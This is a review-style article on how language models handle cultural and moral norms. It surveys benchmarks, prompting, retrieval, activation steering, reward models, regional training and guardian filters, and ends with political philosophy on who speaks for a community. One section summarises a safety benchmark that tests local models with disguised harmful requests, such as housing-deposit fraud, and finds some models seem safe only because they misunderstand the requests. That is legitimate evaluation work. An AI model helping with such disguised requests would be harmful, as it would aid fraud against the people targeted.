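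Ramezani and Xu also pushed the hidden states of LLaMA-2 13B towards "right" while it judged the etiquette stories. The model scored higher overall and wrongly rejected fewer acceptable acts, but it wrongly accepted more unacceptable ones. This would happen if the direction represented approval in general. Ramezani and Xu say that ethics can't be the only cause of the errors and that they don't know why the link arises. All 12 models are small and now old. Still, a developer who plans to keep values fixed and update only the facts should check that the model's reports about a place don't drift towards what the model approves of.

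### Which circumstances change a verdict

A model could describe a town's norms perfectly and still give kinship the wrong weight in its advice. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much 22 models change their verdicts when the circumstances change. They took 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and produced up to three variations of each. One spells out the good that would result, another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaces strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as "your family". The measure is the change in the probability of breaking the rule:

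$\text{shift} = p(\text{break} \mid \text{variation}) - p(\text{break} \mid \text{original})$

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most for relationships (12.2 points), then suffering (10.5), then consequences (8.3). On average, the models shifted most for consequences, then suffering, then relationships. Some models differed, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded more strongly to suffering and relationships.

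Of the three variations, only the change of relationship adds something that might matter morally. The other two emphasize facts already in the dilemma, as a brother who wants a favour presumably would, so a model that changes its verdict is responding to how someone tells the story.

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict its agreement with them about the shifts. GPT-4o mini matched the human verdict 65% of the time, but its shifts correlated with people's at 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes, an older model, matched 35% of verdicts, yet its correlations for consequences and suffering were 0.52 and 0.61. A developer who checks a model against human answers to one version of the nephew question therefore learns little about how it will answer when the nephew is replaced by a neighbour's son.

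The human survey was small, and everything was in English. The study is about circumstances rather than cultures, so it doesn't show whether a model gives relatives less weight than people in a particular town do. It also doesn't show that models should copy the human pattern, a question Sauter and Schirmer leave open. For a ministry, Kazeev and Phan want something close to an adviser who is less swayed by family than most people are. Sauter and Schirmer do show that they could strengthen or weaken these shifts in one small model by adjusting its hidden states, which lowered its scores on general tests by 1 to 3 points.

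### The same question in many languages

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether GPT-4o mini's answers reflect a country's values more closely when the prompt is in a language used there. They asked it 13 questions from two international values surveys, in the languages the surveys had used in each country. The questions ask whether acts such as taking a bribe or getting divorced are justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The prompts named no country, so language was the only cue to which country's values might apply.

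The answers did vary by language, but they didn't preserve the differences between countries. WEIRD countries and the rest came out closer together than they are in the surveys, while differences within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The effect depended on the subject:

- On bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims, the model condemned the act almost completely in nearly every language, more strictly than people do.
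- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. (The paper also describes them as more restrictive than opinion elsewhere, which is hard to square with its finding that WEIRD countries are the more accepting ones.)
- On political violence, which people nearly everywhere reject, the model was more accepting and its answers varied widely between countries.

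Whether the first result is a fault depends on the dispute about values. Kazeev and Phan would want a model to condemn bribery in every language. But anyone who wants the same values everywhere would object to the last result, since the model was more tolerant of political violence in some languages than in others, so its answers fit neither position. These results come from one small, older model, and the details may not hold for newer ones.

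Other studies also suggest that the language of a question is a weak substitute for naming the place. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages. The ratings differed between languages no more for scenarios that depended on how well local institutions work than for scenarios that did not. By that finding, users from a country with corrupt ministries can't rely on their language alone to make the assistant consider that an honest application may be discarded. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) asked people and models for the moral of the same stories in different languages, and nearly all the models gave more similar morals across languages than people did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of 14 languages. The paper suggests that this is partly because the models' morals were poor in general.

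### How tests mislead

A text can look local because of its names and wording. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited 89,253 sentence completions, stories and news reports about 18 occupations, written by 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The researchers extracted 4,562 culturally specific items from the stories and reports, such as Thanksgiving, coq au vin and "Grandma Li". An AI model rated these items as most relevant to the culture of the language they came from, which seems to show that the writing was culturally grounded.

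The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the source language of each item. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original item | 99.1% |
| Its English translation | 72.1% |
| The translation with names masked | 55.8% |

Wording and names accounted for about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance. Some of them reflect real culture, since a festival or a dish can matter in itself, so the last figure may understate what remains. The items also came from only 6.6% of the stories and reports. The warning is still a good one, because an answer in Chinese about the nephew could mention Grandma Li and the Moon Festival and otherwise give the same advice the model would give in Chicago.

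Scores on NormAd, an etiquette benchmark, can overstate or understate a model's cultural knowledge. The full version has 2,615 stories, and for 797 of them the correct answer is "neither", because the benchmark's designers paired the story with a rule from elsewhere that doesn't apply. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that the average accuracy of seven models fell from 78% when the prompt stated the rule to 55% when it gave only a country. Most of that drop came from the "neither" stories. A model can't tell that a rule is irrelevant without seeing it, so the drop is a poor measure of cultural knowledge.

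When Singh and colleagues asked a plain yes-or-no question about the other 1,818 stories and named only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on acceptable and on unacceptable behaviour averaged about 94%. This looks far better than the correlations that Eriksson and colleagues found. Much of the gap probably comes from stories that a polite person could judge without knowing the country. In Ramezani and Xu's version, the post-trained LLaMA-3.1 8B still scored 0.81 with no country named, compared with 0.68 for always giving the more common answer. A model with a good general sense of manners, which Eriksson and colleagues also found, can therefore score well on NormAd without knowing much about how countries differ.

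A model's position among countries on a cultural map can depend on how the survey questions are worded. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten survey questions in 30 wordings that differed in tone and in how they described the respondent. All ten models that gave enough usable answers landed in the self-expression half of the map, so the general Western lean held up, but their exact positions changed with the wording. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other, but moved one of the Qwen models by only 0.11.

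For 49 of 117 model-question pairs, the variation from chance and wording was larger than the variation between models. That comparison is a little strict, because when models are similar, even small variation in each model's answers can exceed the variation between them. But *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites a similar finding that irrelevant changes in style alter a model's stated opinions as much as telling it to answer from a particular culture's perspective.

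Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested eight models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of Nigeria, and found that models with high multiple-choice scores were severely limited in explaining Igbo practices in their own words. AI graders agreed with human graders about the fluency of those explanations but missed the deeper cultural content. A developer who relied on multiple-choice tests and an AI grader could easily conclude that a model was ready for Igbo users when it wasn't.

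Most benchmarks also treat a country as a single culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) cites a survey of 105 benchmarks that found they concentrate heavily on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories. If the kin-minded town and the fairness-minded town are in the same country, a benchmark with one correct answer per country will mark correct advice for one of them as wrong. The review also reports that models show weaker cultural awareness when acting as agents on live websites than when answering isolated questions, so an assistant that contacts the hiring manager itself may do worse than its test scores suggest.

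## Methods for building local norms into a model, and their results

A developer whose model does badly on such tests can make changes ranging from adding a sentence to the prompt to training a new model on regional text. Other methods change the documents a model reads, the numbers inside it as it runs, or the scores that guide its later training.

### Naming a culture in the prompt

Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as someone from a particular place. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested it on five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. Each model answered ten questions from international values surveys, first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The answers give the model a point on a map with two axes, from traditional to secular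 values and from survival to self-expression. Each country also has a point on the map, and the distance between the two points measures how far the model was from that country's values.

With GPT-4o, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the answers moved closer to the survey for 71% of places. One added phrase reduced Jordan's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers already nearly matched Finland's, so the prompt had little room to improve them, and it made them worse because the model portrayed Finnish values inaccurately.

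Changing the wording of the prompt helps some later models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares three prompts, using 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt tells the model that the user is from a particular country, one asks it to answer as someone from there, and one asks it to predict what such a person would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to survey respondents' answers, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1.

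| Model | User is from the country | Answer as someone from there | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 started 0.343 away, so even the prediction prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap. This measure slightly overstates the model's error, because the model gave a single answer while people in a country give a range of answers. If 60% of Jordanians say yes to a question and 40% say no, the best single answer is "yes", which is still 0.4 away.

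An app would most naturally tell the model where the user with the nephew lives. Doing this changed GPT-5.4's answers by 0.166 on the same scale, but hardly any of the change was toward opinion in that country. Someone who wants the same values everywhere might welcome a model that can predict Jordanian opinion without adopting it, but it is harder to see why anyone would want the model's own answers to change without moving closer to local opinion. The improvements were also mostly on questions about religion, gender roles and work. Questions about trust in institutions stayed difficult, which matters a good deal here because that trust affects whether the nephew's family thinks an honest application stands a chance.

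Software can also write the prompts. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) used a program to revise prompts so that a model's answers came closer to survey results. The program's prompts often worked better than handwritten ones, but the quality of the survey limits how well a prompt tuned this way can guide advice.

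### Supplying documents or written norms

Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it adds outside information to the model's input. It is best suited to facts that were rare in the training text. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) used questions about Latin America to test a variant that draws on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, instead of text passages. The variant removed 72% of the base model's errors, or 78% when they built the graph with the benchmark in mind, though ordinary text retrieval still did slightly better.

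Searching the open web helps less. In one comparison in *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions sourced natively in several languages, web search raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.9. The paper attributes the small gain to search engines indexing local sources poorly and to models failing to connect what they find to the question's cultural setting. A curated graph avoids the first problem because people have already added the facts to it.

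More text isn't always better either. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) compared raw journal passages with short cultural facts extracted from them. The raw passages hurt most models' performance more than they helped, perhaps because so much of the text in journal articles covers statistical procedure. Most models did better when they first drafted a hypothetical answer and used it as the search query.

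A model also has to apply what it reads. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about cultural norms, found that GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy among the leading models it tested despite knowing the fewest of the relevant norms. The smallest models did about equally well whether or not they knew the norm, so they apparently couldn't apply what they knew.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, therefore split the work between two models. A norm generator reads the user's situation and writes down the norms that apply, and a second model, the responder, uses this list to answer. They trained the generator on 1,290 examples built from 610 norms. The main measure, coverage, is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching a reference norm. With a Qwen3.5 responder of 4 billion weights, the results on one benchmark were:

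| What the responder received | Coverage |
|---|---|
| The question only | 52.4% |
| Three norms retrieved from the training data | 49.1% or 50.9%, depending on the search method |
| Norms from an untrained 4-billion-weight generator | 75.4% |
| Norms from the trained 9-billion-weight generator | 76.8% |

The untrained generator in the third row is the same released model as the responder, so nearly all the improvement came from having the model list the relevant norms as a separate step, and very little from the special training. Human ratings on 50 scenarios support this. The trained generator scored 73% and an untrained one given three examples scored 75%, a difference well within chance. The untrained model already contained the relevant knowledge, as GPT-4o did in the Japanese pumpkin example.

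Retrieval's poor results here may not apply to retrieval in general. The collection had 610 norms for 124 countries and regions, about five each, so the three closest matches would often have been about a different subject.

Coverage is also a generous measure, because an answer can mention a norm, give bad advice, and still earn full marks. This may explain why the smallest responders gained most in this study, although the smallest models in *CultureForest* couldn't use their knowledge. Repeating a norm from the prompt is easier than applying one unprompted. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their system has no way to resolve conflicts between norms. For the nephew question, the generator might list both "people help their relatives find work" and "staff don't recommend relatives", and the responder would have to choose between them.

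### Steering a model's internal states

Steering reaches inside the model while it runs. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned survey questions into dilemmas with two options, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They ran each training dilemma through the model once with the more secular answer and once with the more traditional one, then averaged the differences between the hidden states to get a direction $v$. When the model faces a new dilemma, they add a multiple of this direction to its hidden state $h$:

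$h' = h + \alpha v$

Increasing $\alpha$ strengthens the effect until it levels off at about 0.5 or 0.6, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its direction. Hu and colleagues built their "Moral Vector" by the same kind of subtraction, using virtues and vices instead of positions on a map of values.

The team tried this on three small open models, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. Steering combined with a prompt about the country brought the models closer to the surveyed positions, on average, than either did alone. But the steering was imprecise, because pushing a model along one axis of the map also moved it 72% to 81% as far along the other.

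Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.474, and suggest that the models mirror this, but that can only be part of the explanation. If countries are spread about equally along both axes, then at that correlation a country one unit further along one axis is on average about 0.47 units further along the other. The models exceeded that figure by more than half.

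Even a perfectly clean push would be a crude way to address the nephew question, because the traditional end of the map reflects answers about God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. A developer who moved a model in that direction to give kinship more weight would also make it stricter about abortion, and might not change its answer about the nephew. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) raises a similar problem with using one direction per country, since a single fixed push would have to be right for six different attributes at once.

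Steering also made the models slightly worse at other tasks. In each model's worst configuration, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by about 2 points for Llama, 3 for Qwen and 8 for Gemma. The dilemmas are also an imperfect proxy for the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers significantly predicted their choices on only six of the ten topics.

### Rewarding answers that follow a norm

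Reward models make a more lasting change because they score answers in place of human raters during post-training and so help set another model's weights. Most reward models score general quality, but *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents one that scores whether an answer suits the culture in which the situation takes place.

They began with 1,636 norms from three existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.5 write everyday situations in which each norm mattered without being stated. This produced 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures. Several language models answered them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which could see the relevant norm, marked each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers paired better answers $y^+$ with worse ones $y^-$ to the same question $x$, and trained the reward model $r$ so that

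$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)]}}$

is high for every pair. If two answers have equal scores, the probability is one half. A lead of 2 points raises it to 88%.

They trained a model with these scores by having it write several answers to each question and reinforcing the ones that scored above the group's average. A second version added a bonus when another model judged that the answer and its stated reasons rested on the right norm. The table shows average marks on 222 test questions.

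| Model | Before training | With a general reward model | With CRISP | With CRISP and the norm bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.71 | 3.60 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.29 | 2.77 | 3.02 | 3.09 |

In one example, someone receives a gift at a farewell party in a German office, where the norm is to open it right away. General reward models gave the highest rank to an answer in which the recipient thanks everyone warmly and saves the gift for later, which is polite but wrong there. With its special training, CRISP ranked the answer in which the recipient opens it in front of the group higher.

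Some of the improvement in the table may come from learning to write answers that GPT-5.6 Sol scores highly, since it marked both the training answers and the test answers. On *CultureForest*, which uses its own marking scheme, the full method raised Qwen3-4B from 56.2 to 60.3 but lowered Qwen3-8B from 60.1 to 58.8. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to badly formatted answers. Two people worked on both papers, so this test isn't fully independent. CRISP training also made answers worse when a model had already identified the norm clearly, and the norm bonus reduced this damage but didn't eliminate it.

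People had little direct part in producing the training signal. DeepSeek extracted 911 of the 1,636 norms from quiz questions and their correct answers, and other models wrote the situations, answers and marks. Two people checked 100 marks and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as much as they agreed with each other. But they were also given the norm, so their agreement shows that the marks follow the norm, but not whether people in that country hold it.

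*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re³Culture, a dataset built mostly from material supplied by more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Language models first filtered the questions, and participants then answered only those they rated as important, distinctive and realistic for their culture. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer, and listed responses to avoid. They did this twice, once for what they thought their community expected and once for what they believed themselves, which could easily be opposites in the nephew case.

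The paper analyzes what a training signal should contain and reports no improvement comparable to CRISP's, but several of its findings bear on the other methods. Yao and colleagues compared each participant's answers to a standard values questionnaire with the values that person ranked highest in actual situations. The questionnaire put pairs of values in the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this weakness may come from the language model that sorted participants' own words into the questionnaire's ten categories. Still, if a person's own questionnaire answers are such a poor guide to how they would rank their values in a given case, a prompt or steering direction aimed at their country's average is unlikely to do better.

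In an earlier collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, people chose between two answers and explained why. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. The share mentioning agreement was 10.4% even for the pairs of answers whose values differed most. A developer who gathers ordinary preferences in a new country will therefore mostly learn which answers people there find helpful.

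People with different values can also give the same final answer. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared about accuracy and the second about public order. Likewise, two people might both tell the user to refuse the brother, one out of fairness to other applicants and the other to protect the family from gossip, but they would disagree if nobody could find out. Re³Culture records the ranking behind each answer, which is much closer to evidence about moral weights than CRISP's marks are.

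### Training a regional model

A developer can also train a model on regional text from the start, or continue a universal model's pretraining on such text. In Japan, several organizations are developing fully open Japanese models through the LLM-jp project. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, from GoTo and Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison with AI Singapore, builds on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. This is cheaper than starting from scratch, but it means Sahabat-AI inherits whatever those models had already learned.

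Regional training makes models more fluent, but it is less clear that it brings their values closer to those of local people. *Fluent but Culturally Distant* (Agarwal et al., 2025) found that Indian regional models matched Indian survey answers no better than global models did, and that an American respondent was a closer match for Indian values than any of the regional models.

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 27 local models, including LLM-jp's and Sahabat-AI's, and ten leading global ones. Their benchmark has 5,500 cases from ten countries. For each country, 450 prompts are disguised requests for help with something harmful, often tied to local institutions, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. Another 100 are innocent requests containing a detail that would offend people there or break a local law. In one prompt for Türkiye, the user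 mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful there. Models generated the candidate prompts, and two native speakers per country made the final selection.

The researchers sorted replies to the harmful requests into those that helped, those that refused, and those that were irrelevant or incoherent. Among the local models, the ones that helped least tended to have the most irrelevant replies, with a correlation of −0.81. Part of that is arithmetic. The three shares satisfy

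$\text{helped} + \text{refused} + \text{irrelevant} = 100\%$

so if every model refused equally often, the correlation would be exactly −1 whatever the reason for the irrelevant replies.

The evidence from individual models is more convincing. CroissantLLM, a small French model, helped with only 8% of harmful requests, a lower rate than eight of the ten global models. But it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test, and the researchers had to discard 22% of its replies to the harmful requests. Of the seven local models that helped with fewer than 35% of requests, four gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. Choi and colleagues call this "comprehension-masked safety". A regulator who looked only at how often a model helps with harmful requests could approve one that hadn't understood them, and a later version of CroissantLLM with better French might be more dangerous.

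The results were worse on cultural details, scored as the share of relevant replies that identified the problem. Most local models scored under 15%, and several scored zero. The global models averaged 49.9%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 76.1%.

Many of the local models are far smaller than the models they are compared with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regional data. *MSQA* found that a local orientation did help on French questions among models of similar size. But several large local models also had substantial gaps, so size can't fully explain the results.

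The global models often missed sensitivities when the relevant detail was buried in a larger request. Recognition averaged 49.9% in those cases, compared with 83.2% when the researchers asked about the same sensitivities directly. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a model used far more of its knowledge when it had to list the norms first. The user with the nephew, who asks for advice about a job, may not even mention that the brother is older or that their mother was listening.

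### Filters that apply written rules

A developer can also leave the advising model unchanged and add a second one, called a guardian model, that reads the conversation and decides whether the assistant broke a rule. Older guardian models have fixed rules built in, while newer ones accept a written policy each time they run. A hospital could write "Do not help staff recommend relatives for posts here", and the hometown association could write a different policy, without anyone retraining a model.

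*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) tests how well 15 models work as filters that apply a written policy to conversations in ten African languages. First, 155 experts in six countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote questions an AI system was likely to mishandle. One question, from Nigeria, concerns a belief among young smokers that their youth protects them from the health risks. GPT-5, rather than the experts, then wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules, and Google Translate translated everything into the African languages. The benchmark therefore tests whether a filter can apply a policy written for an African setting, but not whether people there would have written that policy.

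The scores below combine how many violations a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Everything in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
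| NeMoGuard 8B (fixed rules) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English. This is useful to people who run filters but a problem for local control, since the people who live under a rule may not be able to read the version that works best.

Some of the drop may come from the translations. Abdullahi and colleagues removed pairs with low automatic quality scores and excluded one language, Tumbuka. But native speakers checked the results in only four languages, with one person reading 20 examples in each. Whatever the cause, a developer who tested a filter in English would badly overestimate how well it protects someone who writes in Ewe or Nyanja.

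A filter also can't give advice. It could stop the hospital's assistant from drafting a recommendation for the nephew, but it couldn't suggest how to tell the brother.

### Which methods change moral weights

A method that changes a model more deeply won't necessarily make it treat a local norm as a reason rather than as information. A one-line prompt can do either. "Predict what people in this town expect" yields information about the town, while "Answer as someone from this town would" has the model give each consideration the weight that townspeople would. Regional pretraining changes the model far more, but might teach it little more than vocabulary.

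| Method | What it changes | How it treats a local norm | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a prediction | Input | Information | Almost nothing to run, but limited by what the model knows |
| Prompt to answer as a local | Input | Asks the model to adopt it | Almost nothing to run, with a risk of caricature |
| Retrieval | Input | Information, unless told to follow it | Someone must build and update the collection |
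| Norm generator | Input | Guidance for the answer | An extra model call, and no way to settle conflicts |
| Steering | Hidden states | Shifts broad values | Access to the model's internals, side effects and some lost accuracy |
| Reward model | Weights | Rewards following it | Thousands of marked answers and a training run |
| Regional training | Weights | Mixes facts and values | The most text and computing power, often with weaker general ability |
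| Policy filter | What reaches the user | A binding rule | A second model, which is less reliable in African languages |

CRISP gives norms moral weight more clearly than the other methods do, because an answer that conflicts with the norm gets the lowest mark regardless of its other merits. Tagging training data by culture, by contrast, mostly teaches a model which setting an example belongs to. CRISP's approach does little harm when the norms concern gifts and greetings. But if someone added "people with good jobs find work for their nephews" to the collection, the same procedure would teach a model to help with the favour, and the marking would ignore the other applicants' interests. OpenAI's limit on localization wouldn't clearly rule this out, since it mainly protects facts.

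These studies measured distance from survey answers, agreement with a reference norm, or scores from another model. None measured whether anybody got better advice. On that evidence, a developer answering the nephew question could reasonably start with the inexpensive option of having the model write down what the family and the office each expect before it advises. Somebody would still have to write an instruction for what the model should do when the two lists conflict.

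## Who speaks for a community, and when a local norm should give way

Before anyone can write that instruction, somebody has to decide whose norms go on the two lists. Most of the researchers who tested prompting, steering and training grouped norms by country, because surveys, benchmarks and laws are already organized that way. But both towns can be in the same country, and even siblings may disagree about what they owe each other's children.

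### What a country reveals about a person

Psychologists use a simple ratio, the intraclass correlation or ICC, to measure how far people's answers depend on their country:

$\text{ICC} = \dfrac{\text{variation between countries}}{\text{variation between countries} + \text{variation within them}}$

The ratio would be 100% if people within each country all agreed and only countries differed, and 0% if every country had the same mix of answers. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) calculated it for 243 items in the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. The last column of the table shows how much knowing a stranger's country reduces the typical error in guessing their answer, calculated as $1 - \sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}}$.

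| Subject | Variation between countries | Reduction in the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 17% |
| Religion | 26% | 14% |
| Migration | 17% | 9% |
| Corruption | 17% | 9% |
| Economy | 13% | 7% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 5% |

Even on sexuality, more than two-thirds of the variation in answers is among people in the same country. Suppose one country is a standard deviation more religious than the average country and another is a standard deviation less. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the less religious country will be more religious than a random person from the other about one time in five.

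The importance people attach to family hardly varied between countries, so a user's country is a poor guide to whether family matters to them. It may be a better guide to what valuing family means to them in practice, since two people can both call family very important and disagree about whether this includes finding jobs for nephews.

Greenfield (2013), in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, attributes the large variation in values within countries to people's circumstances. Values adapt to social and economic conditions, and global commerce has widened economic gaps within countries while narrowing those between them. By this account, a lawyer in the capital may share more values with a lawyer abroad than with a farmer two hours away.

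Differences in social makeup don't fully explain why values differ between countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models' answers to value questions with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all European, and examined what predicted how closely a person matched a model. Country explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 personal characteristics together, including income, education and religion. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar social mix barely reduced the gaps between countries.

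Country and personal characteristics together explained at most 43% of the variation. On a narrower set of 21 questions about basic personal values, country mattered much less for most of the models. The measure is also indirect, because two people who differ from a model in opposite directions can get the same score.

Yao and colleagues defend cultural communities as a middle level between one set of values for everybody and a separate set for each user. They argue that knowing a user's community narrows the guess about that user's values, and that a developer needn't assume all its members agree. This is a fair defence of using the community as a first guess, but the usual tests don't check whether a model treats it as only a first guess. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that these tests compare a model's average with a group's average, so a model could score well by giving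 every member of the group the same typical answer.

Labels that group many countries together are worse. For *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners about "Global South", which often covers more than 70 countries. They found that the term tends to imply that these places are all alike and technologically behind, and that researchers feel pressure to use it anyway because funders and American readers recognize it. They recommend working from particular regions and communities. In the nephew question, the country is the right unit for determining which hiring law applies, but a poor one for judging what the user owes the brother.

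### Knowing a norm and wanting to follow it

People can also recognize a norm without wanting to obey it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests models on scenarios where a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. A guest in India, for example, is expected to wait for the host before eating but would rather start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

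Mistral 7B nearly always enforced the custom, even when both people in the scenario would have preferred to drop it, while Llama 3.1 8B was the most lenient model. The country in the scenario shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models allowed people's preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings and enforced customs more in East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. They relaxed a custom least readily when the reason was comfort, habit or convenience.

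The researchers then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States two questions about each scenario: what they would do, and what people would consider appropriate. The gap between the answers is

$\Delta = p_{\text{own choice}} - p_{\text{norm}}$

where each $p$ is the share who allowed the preference. A positive gap means that people would take more liberties themselves than they think proper. The gap was positive in Brazil and India, slightly positive in the United Kingdom, and negative in the United States and South Africa. That doesn't fit the picture of free Westerners and dutiful everyone else, although the gaps were modest. (The paper also reports 4,098 judgements, whereas 200 people answering two questions about seven scenarios each would give 2,800.)

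The Qwen, GPT and Llama models chose the custom more often than these people did, and OLMo chose the preference more often. DeepSeek and Mistral came closest to matching people's choices. This is odd, since Mistral was the strictest model in the main test and Llama the most lenient. The question was worded differently in the two tests, so a model's strictness about customs seems to depend a good deal on the wording. The models' uncertainty was only weakly correlated with how much people disagreed about a scenario, with a best correlation of 0.24.

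People agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes a norm seem more negotiable. A Brazilian who reads about a Finnish sauna knows little beyond the stated custom, whereas a Finn knows when people ignore it. Developers of cultural datasets often treat agreement among annotators as a sign of quality. If they kept only the items with high agreement, they could favour the judgements of people who know the place least.

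The test allows only two answers, so it can't give credit for a compromise such as helping the nephew apply elsewhere. GPT-4o also wrote the personal preferences, and most of the models tested are small. But asking both questions is a good idea because, in the kin-minded town, the answers would help separate a duty people endorse from one they perform because they think their neighbours expect it.

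### Whose answer counts as the community's

If a developer looks to a town rather than a country for local norms, somebody has to answer on the town's behalf, probably somebody who already has influence there. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made this objection to special rights for cultural groups. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she argued that such rights often reinforce the hierarchies inside those groups, whereas women who claim rights as women don't gain control over weaker women by doing so.

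Okin wanted separate discussions with a group's women, especially its young women. An older woman may defend a custom that has limited her life, partly because she earned her standing by raising her children to follow it. In a 2001 lecture, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin added the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that people who can leave an arrangement easily have more say within it. If a husband can divorce at will and his wife can't, he has more say in their disagreements while they are married.

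The custom of finding jobs for nephews benefits people with posts to hand out and people who are owed favours. In the running case, nobody has yet asked the nephew what he wants. If the hometown association wrote the rules for its assistant, its committee might not include a nephew who would rather be a carpenter, or a niece for whom nobody ever requests a job.

Bhikhu Parekh, a political theorist who defends group rights, agreed that practices such as forced marriage are evil on any moral view. But in *Varied Moral World* he thought outsiders should demand respect for certain basic rights "but go no further". He argued that inequality is hard to define beyond clear cases of harm, since in some societies young women rank below men while grandmothers rank above them. When women accept their position, dismissing them as indoctrinated denies them the equality that feminists want for them, he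 argued, though he conceded that they often are brainwashed. He also thought that a community that outsiders constantly harass is likely to unite against them instead of reforming.

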